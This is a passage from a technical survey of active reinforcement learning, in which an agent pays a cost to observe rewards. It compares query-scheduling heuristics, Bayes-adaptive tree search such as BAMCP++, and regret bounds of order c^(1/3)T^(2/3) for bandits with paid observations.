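Simulated Query Rollout (SQR), another method from Krueger and colleagues, chooses $N$ for First-N by simulation. It samples many environments from the agent's belief, runs the agent through all the episodes in each environment with each value of $N$ from a short list, and picks the $N$ with the highest average return after subtracting query costs.

The earlier example of one unknown arm and one known arm illustrates this comparison. The unknown arm has a uniform prior, the known arm has a mean reward of 0.5, and there are 1,000 rounds. The agent queries the unknown arm $N$ times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The table gives its expected gain over an agent that never queries. These gains can be calculated exactly here, whereas SQR would estimate them from simulated runs.

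| Query cost | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 9 | N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 112 | 116 |
| 1 | 0 | 82 | 97 | 104 | 92 |
| 10 | 0 | 73 | 70 | 23 | −133 |

The best candidate falls from 25 to 9 to 1 as the cost rises. Each simulated run includes all the later rounds, so SQR doesn't undervalue early queries the way the one-step calculation does.

SQR can compare only a few candidates because simulating every episode many times is slow. Approximate SQR (ASQR) is faster because it assumes that the agent learns the queried rewards directly, without visiting the states where they occur. It therefore ignores the time and reward the agent gives up to reach those states. A variant called "ASQR in the loop" reruns ASQR at the start of every episode so that $N$ fits the time remaining. In the example above, with $c = 1$ and the same uniform belief, the best candidate would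 be 1 instead of 9 if only 100 rounds remained.

Both methods still use the same $N$ for every state-action pair. They also depend on the agent's belief, because the simulated environments come from it. If the belief exaggerates the differences between rewards, querying looks more worthwhile in simulation than it is.

### A separate N for each action

Krueger and colleagues' value-of-information rules give each state-action pair its own number of queries:

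$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}(s,a)}{c}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of episodes left, $k$ controls how much the agent queries, and $\text{VOI}(s,a)$ is the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent queries each state-action pair until it has done so $N(s,a)$ times. Multiplying both sides by $c$ shows that the agent allows the total query cost to reach a fraction $k$ of the total expected gain. Unavoidable actions normally get $N = 0$.

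The two versions of the rule differ in how they estimate VOI. Greedy VOI, the measure described earlier, compares the current agent with one that also knows this reward. Omniscient VOI compares an agent that knows every reward except this one with one that knows them all.

Suppose an agent chooses between two paths in each episode. It knows that the right path gives a total reward of 1.6. The left path has two steps, each with a reward that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays the same in every episode. The left path's expected total is 1, so the agent goes right. If it learned that one of the left rewards was 1, its estimate for the left path would rise to only 1.5, and the agent would still go right. Greedy VOI is therefore zero for both rewards, and the agent never queries either.

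Knowing both rewards would help, though. With probability 1/4 both are 1, and the agent gains 0.4 per episode by switching, so knowing both is worth 0.1 per episode on average. Omniscient VOI accounts for this. If the other reward is already known to be 1, which happens half the time, learning this one leads to a switch half the time, so the average gain is 0.1. But Omniscient VOI assigns 0.1 to each reward, although learning both gains only 0.1 in total.

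Both versions use the value of perfect information, though Krueger and colleagues planned to try the value of sample information next. In the example, with 4,096 episodes left, $c = 1$ and $k = 1$, Omniscient VOI gives $N = 410$ for each left reward, even though one query of each would be enough. If the rewards were noisy, the agent would need more than one query, but the formula doesn't include how many. An agent that recalculated the value after each query would stop sooner.

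The formula also leaves out the reward an agent gives up to reach the state it wants to query. Each trip down the left path earns 0.6 less on average than the right path. If the agent made all 410 trips, it would lose about 246 in reward and incur 820 in query costs, for an expected gain of at most 410. The loss can be larger when transitions are random and the agent needs several attempts to reach a state.

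### Results on the chain, the long-Y and the grid

Krueger and colleagues compared the rules for MDPs over 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10, in three small environments: the 10-state chain and the long-Y described earlier, and a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. At $c = 10$, one query cancels the reward from ten visits to the grid's best square. The agent knew the transitions and the number of episodes, but not the rewards. Their graphs cover the chain and the long-Y.

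The value-of-information rules beat uniform querying in the long-Y but queried too much on the chain. At the higher query cost, never querying did well on the chain.

The agent's prior helps explain this last result. The agent assumed that each mean reward came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which Krueger and colleagues call somewhat optimistic for these environments. Under that prior, knowing two rewards before choosing between them is worth about 0.56 on average. But the rewards along most of the chain are all zero, so knowing them is worth nothing. A rule that uses this prior to estimate the value of a query will therefore query too often, and at $c = 10$ each unnecessary query has a large cost. An agent that never queries avoids those costs but never learns where the reward is.

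Krueger and colleagues concluded that it helps to revise the querying plan during a run, as ASQR in the loop does, and to treat state-action pairs differently from one another, as the value-of-information rules do. They also warned that the results "should not be taken as a rigorous evaluation" of the algorithms. These rules are early heuristics, tested on small problems. Tucker and colleagues in 2023 and Schur and colleagues in 2026 later developed bandit rules with proven limits on regret.

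## Tree search over the agent's beliefs

Schulze and Evans also tried treating the choice of action and the choice of whether to query the reward as one planning problem, rather than adding a query rule to an ordinary learning method. The agent solves this problem approximately by simulating possible futures.

### Turning learning into planning

The exact method for small bandits plans with the agent's belief as the state. In an MDP, the agent can plan in the same way over pairs $(s, b)$ of a state and a belief. The chance of moving from one pair to another follows from the belief, so this larger problem has no unknowns and is an ordinary MDP with a very large state space, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) explain in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the best policy in this MDP is also the best way to act in the original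 problem, given what the agent believes.

Active reinforcement learning needs two changes to this construction. Each action $a$ becomes two actions, $(1,a)$ with a query and $(0,a)$ without one. An unqueried action returns the null symbol $\bot$, so the agent updates only its belief about transitions.

In a fixed model, a query has a cost and no benefit. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the two versions of an action lead to different beliefs, so

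$$Q\big((s,b),(1,a)\big) - Q\big((s,b),(0,a)\big) = \text{EVSI}(a) - c.$$

An agent that plans correctly in the larger MDP therefore needs no separate rule for querying. The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* uses a similar construction for problems where observing the state has a cost. It replaces each action with an observed and an unobserved version and subtracts the observation cost from the reward.

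Planning over pairs of states and beliefs is difficult. According to *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian exploration, there are usually too many pairs to enumerate, and the agent has to recalculate its belief every time it reaches a new state. A common shortcut is to hold the belief fixed during planning and use the average model. This fails in active reinforcement learning because the agent would again be planning with a fixed model and would never query.

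### How BAMCP searches

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP), explores only a small part of the larger MDP. Before each real action, it builds a search tree whose root is the agent's current state and belief. Each node stands for a possible future history, and the tree grows through many simulations. Each simulation has five steps:

1. **Sample a model.** The algorithm draws one complete set of rewards and transitions from the agent's current belief and uses it for the whole simulation.
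2. **Select.** At each node $n$ already in the tree, it takes the action with the highest value of
$$Q(n,(i,a)) + u\sqrt{\frac{\log N(n)}{N(n,(i,a))}},$$
where $Q$ is the average return from earlier simulations that took this action, $N$ counts visits, and $u$ controls how much the search explores. An action with few visits gets a larger bonus.
3. **Expand.** On reaching a history not yet in the tree, it adds one new node.
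4. **Roll out.** It plays the remaining steps with a cheap default policy and adds no more nodes.
5. **Back up.** It updates every node on the path with the return $R$ that followed, using $Q \leftarrow Q + (R - Q)/N$.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then updates its belief using the real observation and searches again.

The algorithm doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree if it samples a model only at the root. Suppose an arm succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time and the agent considers both rates equally likely, so half the simulations use each model. If the agent queries, 80% of the simulations that reach the "success" node come from the better model, which is the probability Bayes' rule would give. If the agent doesn't query, it observes the null symbol under either model, so simulations from both models reach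 the same node in equal numbers and the belief stays at one half. Guez and colleagues prove that root sampling produces the correct belief at every node.

The original version assumed known rewards and uncertain transitions. Schulze and Evans adapted it by making the rewards uncertain too and charging $c$ for each simulated query. Their rollouts never query, because the default policy doesn't learn and would gain nothing from a query.

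Letting the agent choose whether to query makes the tree wider. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, a node in an ordinary bandit has four possible successors. In the active version it has six, two for each queried arm and one for each unqueried arm. Over 15 rounds, this gives about 470 billion histories instead of about 1 billion. Many of these histories lead to the same belief, but Guez and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they merged equivalent histories in their own problems.

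### Why the search undervalues queries

BAMCP's default policy is a Q-learner trained on the rewards the agent has observed. In an ordinary problem, this steers rollouts towards actions that have given high rewards. In active reinforcement learning, an agent that has never queried has observed no rewards, so its rollouts are close to random.

Suppose there are two arms, 15 rounds, a query cost of 0.5 and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each arm. An agent that never queries has an expected total of 7.5. If it queries one arm in the first round, its estimate for that arm moves to 0.75 or 0.25. It can then play the better-looking arm, for an average reward of 0.625 per round, which brings its expected total to 8.75 after subtracting the query cost. But if a simulated agent queries and then picks arms at random, it still averages 0.5 per round, and its expected total is 7.0. In simulation, the query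 therefore appears to lose 0.5, although it gains 1.25 if the agent uses the result.

Schulze and Evans call the result a vicious circle. The Q-learner can learn only if the agent queries, and the agent queries only if simulated queries lead to more reward. That happens only if the simulated agent uses the answers, but a random rollout ignores them. Even after one arm has given a reward ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rollout is just as likely to pick the other arm.

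The search can escape this circle in principle, because once the tree has grown below a query, the selection rule in those nodes will favour the arm that did well. But the tree can be slow to grow there, since each simulation adds only one node and few simulations go to an action whose early results look poor.

### The two repairs in BAMCP++

BAMCP++, Schulze and Evans's modified algorithm, changes how the tree grows and how the rollouts choose actions.

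The first change, delayed tree expansion, reduces noise by running several rollouts from a new node before the selection rule starts choosing among its actions. In the example above, the return from one random rollout over the last 14 rounds has a standard deviation of about 3.9, while the query is worth only 1.25. After an unlucky first result, the search may rarely try querying for a long time. Averaging 16 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about 1.

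Averaging many random rollouts wouldn't be enough, because the average still puts the query 0.5 behind. The second change, episodic rollouts, addresses this bias. At the start of each simulation, BAMCP++ copies the Q-learner and trains the copy on the rewards that the simulated agent queries. The rollout then picks actions at random, with higher probabilities for actions to which the copy assigns higher values. If a simulated query reveals a success, the rest of that simulation will tend to play the successful arm.

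The copy doesn't need to use the answer perfectly. In the two-armed example, the agent gains an average of 0.125 in each later round that it plays the better-looking arm instead of a random one, so four such rounds offset the query cost.

Episodic rollouts take longer, so the agent completes fewer simulations in the same time. Schulze and Evans compare the design to DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which also uses a fast learned model to guide a slower search.

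### What the convergence guarantee covers

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's value estimate at the root converges to the optimal value, up to a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. This guarantee also holds for the active version because it too is a search in an MDP. The changes in BAMCP++ preserve the guarantee, since the tree eventually covers everything the rollouts previously estimated.

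The guarantee is that enough simulations before each decision will produce a plan that is optimal for the agent's prior. An agent with a misleading prior can therefore plan perfectly and still query too much or too little. The proof doesn't establish how many simulations are enough. Guez and colleagues note that their selection rule has no finite-time regret bound and can go wrong for long periods when the best policy lies in a part of the tree where most rewards are low. Queries create this situation because their cost comes immediately and most continuations make no use of the answer.

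Near ties between actions also slow the search. In one test, the search converged slowly when an agent chose between a sure reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm with a Beta(17,19) belief, whose optimal values were about 10.084 and 10.088 respectively. Choosing the wrong action in a near tie loses little reward, though. Missing an early query that would have gained many times its cost loses much more.

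### The two-armed test

Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP with BAMCP++ on two arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5. Both algorithms used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and 200,000 simulations per decision, and were tested on horizons of up to 40 rounds. Schulze and Evans averaged the results over 100 runs.

For horizons longer than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ mostly earned close to what a player would earn by always picking the better arm and paying for three queries. At 40 rounds, that player would earn 30.5, against 20 for random choice. BAMCP's earnings stayed closer to those of random choice. With 30 rounds it almost never queried, and with 50 it queried with low probability, although the optimal agent would have queried with certainty in the first few rounds.

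BAMCP++ also failed at shorter horizons. With 12 rounds, the optimal agent would query. Querying once and then committing to the better-looking arm already gains 0.875 on average, but BAMCP++ did not find this plan. With 15 rounds, its value estimate was still higher for not querying after 100,000 simulations. Schulze and Evans argue that this happens because a query is worthwhile only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards, so most simulated futures that start with a query turn out badly.

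The agent would not have to use the answer flawlessly to come out ahead in this problem, since using it in 5 of the 11 remaining rounds would be enough. But the search estimates an action's value by averaging every simulation that took it, including those in which the simulated agent went on to test bad arms or make pointless extra queries. The average rises towards the value of the best plan only after the search stops exploring other plans.

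The test is limited evidence for BAMCP++ because it used only one pair of arms. Their gap of 0.6 is also wider than the average of about 0.4 under the agent's prior, which makes the better arm easier to find. Schulze and Evans compared the algorithms with a player who knows the best arm rather than with the Bayes-optimal policy, which they considered too hard to compute. But for two arms and 40 rounds, the exact method described earlier needs a table of only about 136,000 entries, fewer than the number of simulations BAMCP++ runs for one decision.

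The same weakness appears when the agent observes its rewards at no cost. Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on Double-Loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent can go round either of two loops and must complete the better one to benefit. BAMCP had done very well in earlier work with loops of length 4. With 10,000 simulations per decision, its performance fell quickly as the loops got longer, and by length 10 it was no better than a simple Q-learner. Here too, exploration is worthwhile only if the agent can exploit the discovery many times, and the search must simulate that repetition to estimate the benefit.

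### Larger MDPs

The larger experiments compared BAMCP++ with First-N and the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH), each combined with a Q-learner. Schulze and Evans generated 25 random MDPs with 5 states and 3 actions, and used the Late Fork and Early Fork problems with 4 or 5 steps per episode and 30 or 50 episodes. In every experiment, the query cost was 0.5 and BAMCP++ ran 200,000 simulations per decision. The table gives mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets. "Early5-50" means Early Fork with 5 steps and 50 episodes.

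| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 (8.8) | 55.7 (16) | 48.5 (17) |
| Late4-30 | 28.2 (0.7) | 26.1 (2.9) | 25.1 (9.0) |
| Late5-30 | 27.4 (0.2) | 25.6 (2.5) | 25.7 (8.2) |
| Early4-30 | 25.9 (1.9) | 24.5 (2.5) | 22.8 (11) |
| Early5-30 | 23.8 (3.7) | 23.7 (2.5) | 22.8 (10) |
| Late4-50 | 45.2 (0.7) | 46.3 (7.6) | 41.7 (12) |
| Late5-50 | 43.5 (1.0) | 45.2 (5.3) | 42.1 (13) |
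| Early4-50 | 41.2 (3.2) | 43.2 (8.8) | 40.1 (17) |
| Early5-50 | 32.9 (6.9) | 42.9 (5.5) | 39.3 (16) |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, and this held over a range of settings for both algorithms. BAMCP++ had an advantage on these MDPs because its prior was the distribution that generated them. Schulze and Evans tuned BAMCP++ and First-N on the random MDPs and kept those settings for the forks. They tuned MCCH separately for every row, but it still came last in most rows.

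BAMCP++ had the highest mean on all four fork problems with 30 episodes, and First-N had the highest mean on all four with 50. An agent can earn at most 1 per episode on these problems, and loss is the shortfall from that maximum. On Early Fork with 5 steps, First-N lost 6.3 over 30 episodes and 7.1 over 50. It makes its queries near the start, so extra episodes add little loss. BAMCP++ lost 6.2 over 30 episodes but 17.1 over 50, so most of the extra loss came from the longer horizon.

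A longer horizon should make querying easier to justify because the agent has more time to use the answers, and it does for First-N. For the tree search, it also makes the tree larger. Early5-50 lasts 250 steps, and the choice of whether to query at each step gives about $10^{75}$ query patterns, even before counting the agent's choices of path. With the same 200,000 simulations as on the smaller problems, the search is much less likely to sample a good plan for exploring and then using what it found. The effect is worse on Early Fork than on Late Fork because the agent has to combine several rewards along a path before it can tell which path is better. The prior may have added to the problem, since it was shaped by random MDPs without the fixed transitions of the forks.

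### Cheaper rules on the same test

Tucker and colleagues later repeated the two-armed test over 100 trials. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, MCCH did better than BAMCP++. At short horizons where BAMCP++ still performed at chance, MCCH came close to the player who makes three queries.

Tucker and colleagues' other algorithms did worse than chance on this test at their usual setting of $\delta = 0.5$. The parameter $\delta$ is meant to bound the probability that the algorithms' confidence intervals are wrong. When Tucker and colleagues instead tuned it for performance, raising it as high as 250, two of the algorithms matched or beat both BAMCP++ and MCCH. The guarantee no longer applied at that setting, because a probability can't exceed 1. With only 40 rounds, intervals wide enough to be safe require more queries than the agent can make up for in later reward.

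Tucker and colleagues also say that BAMCP++ takes much more computation than the other methods. At 200,000 simulations per decision, a 40-round run takes 8 million simulations, whereas MCCH evaluates one formula per round. This is a strong case against tree search for small bandits, where the optimal policy queries for a while and then stops. In an MDP the agent also has to decide where to query, and the random-MDP results suggest that planning can help with that.

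### Recent planners for related problems

Planners from 2025 and 2026 address several of the obstacles that stopped BAMCP++, but not in problems where learning an unknown reward function has a cost.

VOIMCP, from *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026), is the closest in design. It plans for agents that only partially observe the state. Each action has one version that uses the next observation and another that ignores it and returns a null observation. Observations are free, but ignoring them keeps the tree narrow, so the same number of simulations can look further ahead. During the search, VOIMCP lowers the score of the observing version by a fraction $\kappa$ of its estimated value. It outperformed the standard tree-search method on three benchmark problems, with between 100 and 1,000 simulations per search.

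Laouar and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable exploration bonus, the error in the expected value at the root shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to constants, for any number of simulations $n$. This answers part of the complaint about missing finite-time bounds, but the constants matter when a problem runs for 250 steps. Laouar and colleagues also warn that if the search fails to detect that observations are valuable, it may keep ignoring them. BAMCP fails in the same way when observing rewards has a cost.

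Another approach changes the estimate at the edge of the tree. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) replaces hand-designed rollouts with a score that adds expected information gain to expected reward, so an observation can raise the score even if no simulation has used it. This would break the vicious circle, but the information gained can be useless. On Late Fork, for example, the bonus would reward an agent for querying actions it cannot avoid. In the experiments of Laouar and colleagues, a method that favoured observations with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, performed worst on all three benchmarks.

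Planning when to observe a state is also easier in one respect than planning when to observe a reward. Measuring the state can improve the next action, so a short search can detect the benefit, whereas a reward observation often has to recover its cost over many later rounds. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study an agent that decides when to send a phone user health prompts and when to ask the user to fill in a survey. A survey reveals the user's hidden state but may make the user less engaged later. The reward can be hidden too, but the agent knows how it depends on the state. Gao, Xu and colleagues note that an agent learning hidden rewards will eventually stop measuring, while an agent tracking a changing state may need to measure indefinitely.

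A planner could avoid simulating all those rounds by learning to estimate their value. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to represent the agent's belief and predict later returns, and updates the belief inside each simulation. Its planner looks only one to four steps ahead. More planning helped on a small grid but slightly hurt on a function-optimization task. The gains are hard to judge because the standard method used for comparison failed to learn. Observing rewards had no cost in either task. If it did, the network would have to learn the value of a better belief before the agent had queried enough to benefit from one.

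## How regret grows with the price of a reward observation in bandits

Schur and colleagues prove that a bandit agent loses nothing by following a two-phase policy, which makes every query first and then commits to one arm. The agent can therefore decide when to query without searching through possible futures. It only has to choose which arms to query and when to stop, which leads to a simple formula for how regret grows with the query cost $c$ and the horizon $T$.

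### Querying first and committing afterwards

Schur and colleagues take an arbitrary policy, which may mix queried and unqueried rounds in any order, and build a two-phase policy with the same expected regret.

1. The new agent simulates the original policy from round 1 to round $T$.
2. Whenever the simulated policy queries an arm, the new agent plays that arm in the next real round, pays $c$ and feeds the observed reward into the simulation.
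3. Whenever the simulated policy plays an arm without querying, the new agent adds the arm to a list and uses no real round. The simulation can continue because the original policy would not have seen a reward there either.
4. When the simulation ends, the new agent has used $m$ real rounds and has $T-m$ arms on its list. It draws one arm at random from the list and plays it without querying in all the remaining rounds.

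Both policies make the same queries, so they have the same query costs and lose the same reward in the queried rounds. In the other $N = T-m$ rounds, the original policy loses the sum of the gaps of the arms on the list. The new policy loses $N$ times the gap of one arm drawn at random from the list, which equals the same sum on average.

Suppose a policy for 1,000 rounds makes 100 queries, then plays arm A in 630 of the unqueried rounds and arm B in 270. If B has a gap of 0.1, the policy loses 27 in those rounds. The two-phase version has a 70% chance of losing nothing and a 30% chance of losing 90, which also averages 27. Its loss in a single run is less predictable, which is consistent with the lemma because the lemma concerns only expected regret.

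The random draw makes the proof work, but a sensible agent would commit to the arm that looks best after all its queries. This often improves on the original policy, which plays some of its unqueried rounds before it has all its observations. For example, with a horizon of 10,000, a policy that queries with probability $1/t$ makes about ten queries, nearly half of them after round 100. An agent that made ten queries in the first ten rounds could use all ten observations for almost the whole run.

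Krueger and colleagues gave the informal reason in 2016. An agent that doesn't query starts the next round with the same information and fewer rounds left, so a query can only have become less valuable. Efroni and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a fixed budget, any policy with at most $B$ queries has a counterpart that queries in exactly the first $B$ rounds and has the same expected regret. Schur and colleagues' result also covers policies that use the rewards observed so far to decide how many queries to make.

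The argument holds only if each arm's reward distribution stays the same throughout. If a treatment became less effective halfway through a trial because bacteria had grown resistant, queries at the start would not reveal the change. The argument also fails when the agent sees a context, such as the patient's age, before it acts, because the rounds then no longer look alike. An unfamiliar kind of patient may arrive late in the trial, when a query about that patient is worth more than another query about a familiar one. Efroni and colleagues give an example with two kinds of context, in which an adversary shows the first kind only in rounds when the agent's budget has just grown. An agent that spends its budget as soon as possible then learns nothing about the second kind, and its regret is at least $T/4$.

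The number of queries the agent should make also depends on the horizon. When the horizon is unknown, Tucker and colleagues have the agent guess it and double the guess whenever the run lasts longer, keeping its old observations. The agent may then start querying again after it has stopped.

### Balancing query costs against mistakes

Suppose the agent makes $n$ queries spread over a few arms. The average of $n$ noisy rewards typically has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the agent may commit to an arm that is worse than the best by about that much. Over $T$ rounds, this loses about $T/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, the total regret is

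$$\text{Regret}(n) \approx cn + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Results on ordinary bandits support the second term. Good algorithms for these bandits have a regret of order $\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) point out in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that if the agent then draws an arm at random, in proportion to how often it has played each one, that arm's expected gap equals the agent's average regret per round so far, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The term $T/\sqrt n$ therefore covers the reward lost both during and after the queries.

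No agent can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. Efroni and colleagues prove that an agent that makes at most $B$ queries on average in every bandit with $K$ arms loses at least the smaller of $T\sqrt{K/B}/140$ and $T/140$ in some such bandit.

To find the best number of queries, set the derivative of the total to zero. This gives $c = T/(2n^{3/2})$, so

$$n^* = \left(\frac{T}{2c}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{Regret}(n^*) = 3cn^* \approx 1.89\, c^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

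At this point the agent loses twice as much reward as it pays in query costs. The table shows the result for 10,000 rounds.

| Query cost | Queries | Total query cost | Lost reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1,170 | 146 | 292 | 439 |
| 1 | 292 | 292 | 585 | 877 |
| 8 | 73 | 585 | 1,170 | 1,754 |
| 64 | 18 | 1,170 | 2,339 | 3,509 |

If each query costs eight times as much, the agent makes a quarter as many queries and its regret only doubles. If the horizon is eight times as long, total regret is four times as large, so regret per round halves. In an ordinary bandit, regret per round halves when the horizon is only four times as long.

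Choosing a somewhat wrong number of queries adds little to the total. Twice the best number raises the total by about 14%, and half the best number raises it by about 11%. But ten times the best number multiplies the total by 3.5, and a tenth of the best number multiplies it by 2.1.

The formula fails at very low prices because the agent can't query more than $T$ times. The best number of queries reaches $T$ when $c = 1/(2\sqrt T)$, which is 0.005 for 10,000 rounds. When $c$ is below about $T^{-1/2}$, ignoring constants, the agent can query in every round and pay at most about $\sqrt T$, so the ordinary exploration regret, of order $\sqrt T$, dominates. When $c$ is about as large as $T$, the formula gives a regret of order $T$, which is no better than never querying. With 10,000 rounds, these limits are 0.01 and 10,000, so the price rises by a factor of a million between them while regret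 rises by a factor of about a hundred.

Krueger and colleagues explain why regret grows with a higher power of the horizon $T$ here than in an ordinary bandit. Telling apart two arms with a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses only $\Delta$ each time it plays the worse arm, so it loses about $1/\Delta$ while learning which arm is better. When each observation costs $c$, learning this costs about $c/\Delta^2$. An agent that never learns it may lose $T\Delta$. The hardest gap is the one where these two losses are equal. In an ordinary bandit that gap is $T^{-1/2}$, which gives a regret of $\sqrt T$. With paid observations it is $(c/T)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the hardest gap is about 0.05. A much larger gap takes few observations to detect, and with a much smaller one the agent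 loses little by playing the worse arm.

By the same calculation, with a budget of $n$ queries, each extra query reduces the loss $T/\sqrt n$ by about $T/(2n^{3/2})$. With 10,000 rounds, the hundredth query reduces the lost reward by about 5, and the thousandth by about 0.16. These reductions are the shadow prices described earlier, for a bandit whose gaps make the problem as hard as possible for that budget.

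### Why no algorithm can do better

Tucker and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their proof uses a bandit with $K$ coins, each of which gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. One coin, picked at random and unknown to the agent, lands heads with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The rest are fair, so the gap is $\varepsilon/2$.

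1. Imagine first that all the coins are fair. The agent has only $T$ plays to divide among them, so at most a third of the coins can average more than $3T/K$ plays. The coin picked to be biased has at least a 2/3 chance of being one of the others. Each of those coins gets at most $6T/K$ plays with probability at least 1/2. The agent therefore neglects the picked coin, in this sense, with probability at least 1/3.
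2. Now make the picked coin biased. The agent can respond only to the flips it pays to see. With $n$ observed flips, the probability of anything the agent does can change by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. It still neglects the better coin with probability at least $1/3 - \varepsilon\sqrt n$.
3. An agent that neglects the better coin plays fair coins in at least $T - 6T/K$ rounds and loses $\varepsilon/2$ on average in each.

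Adding the query costs gives

$$\text{Regret} \ \ge\ \frac{(K-6)\,T\varepsilon}{2K}\left(\frac13 - \varepsilon\sqrt n\right) + cn.$$

Tucker and colleagues set $\varepsilon = (c/T)^{1/3}$. The agent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2 = (T/c)^{2/3}$ observations to have a good chance of finding the better coin, which together cost on the order of $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If it makes far fewer, it loses reward on the order of $T\varepsilon$, which is also $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, the better coin lands heads about 52.3% of the time, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about 460 observations.

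Minimising the right-hand side over $n$ gives a regret of about $0.10\,c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when there are 100 coins. The factor $K-6$ makes the bound useless with six coins or fewer. The proof also treats $n$ as fixed, whereas an agent can use what it has seen so far to decide whether to continue.

Schur and colleagues' later proof covers two or more arms and agents that adapt their querying. For two arms with the same price $c$, it compares two bandits whose rewards have normal noise with variance 1. One arm has a mean of 1/2 in both bandits, while the other, the uncertain arm, has a mean of $1/2+\Delta$ in the first and $1/2-\Delta$ in the second. If the agent queries the uncertain arm at least $1/(4\Delta^2)$ times on average in the first bandit, it pays at least $c/(4\Delta^2)$. If it queries less often, its observations are too similar to tell the bandits apart reliably, and it loses at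 least about $0.076\,T\Delta$ in one of them.

The two losses are equal, at about $0.11\,c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ each, when $\Delta$ is about $1.5\,(c/T)^{1/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, any agent therefore has a regret of at least about 52 in one of the two bandits. The earlier estimate of 877 is 17 times as large, so the theory establishes how regret scales but not its actual amount.

The budget result of Efroni and colleagues leads to the same rate. Let $B$ be the largest average number of queries an agent makes in any bandit with $K$ arms. Its worst-case regret is at least $cB$ from query costs and at least $T\sqrt{K/B}/140$ from lost reward. For any $B$, the larger of these bounds is at least of order $(cK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, as long as $c$ is not so high that the agent should never query. Schur and colleagues prove the same dependence on the number of arms directly, and one of their algorithms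 matches it up to logarithmic factors.

The exponents also hold when the agent can pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms it didn't play. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, study this model with a context of $d$ numbers that determines the average losses. Their algorithms have a regret of order $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, against an adversary who can change the losses from round to round.

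These are worst-case rates, in which the hardest gap shrinks as the horizon grows. If the gap is fixed, regret can grow much more slowly. For two arms with a gap of $\Delta$ and normal rewards of variance $\sigma^2$, Schur and colleagues prove that the regret of any consistently good policy eventually grows at least as fast as

$$2\sigma^2\, \frac{\Delta + 2c}{\Delta^2}\, \log T.$$

The term with $c$ covers queries of both arms, because the agent has to check both. With $c = 0$, the lower bound is the familiar $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta$ for ordinary bandits. For a fixed gap, the lower bound grows linearly with $c$. In the worst case, regret grows only with the cube root of $c$, because the hardest gap widens as $c$ increases and so takes fewer queries to detect.

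### The Fixed-N algorithm

Tucker and colleagues turn the calculation of $n^*$ into an algorithm called Fixed-N. The designer chooses an ordinary bandit algorithm whose expected regret after $n$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt n$, for some constant $C$. The agent follows this algorithm and queries in each of the first

$$n = \left(\frac{TC}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

rounds. After that it keeps choosing arms by the same algorithm, but without new observations. Unlike First-N, which fixes the number of queries for each state-action pair, Fixed-N sets the total number of queries and lets the base algorithm divide them among the arms.

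The regret guarantee requires the algorithm to do no worse per round after it stops querying rewards than it did on average while querying. Tucker and colleagues call this the uniform regret assumption and say it holds for popular algorithms such as Thompson sampling and UCB, which plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The assumption rules out most methods that explore for a fixed period and then commit, because their separate phases have very different losses.

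Under this assumption, the agent loses at most $C\sqrt n$ during the queries, or $C/\sqrt n$ per round on average, and no more than that per round afterwards. Its total regret is therefore at most $cn + TC/\sqrt n$. The choice of $n$ above minimises this bound and gives a regret of order $c^{1/3}(TC)^{2/3}$. If an algorithm may not satisfy the second half of the assumption, the random draw described by Bubeck and colleagues avoids the problem. The agent commits to an arm drawn in proportion to its past plays, so its expected loss per round equals its earlier average.

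The constant $C$ also determines how regret depends on the number of arms, $K$. For UCB, $C$ grows as $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors, so the regret of Fixed-N grows as $K^{1/3}$. Schur and colleagues say that Tucker and colleagues' bounds grow as $K^{2/3}$, but this may be a mix-up of notation, because Tucker and colleagues use $K$ for the constant.

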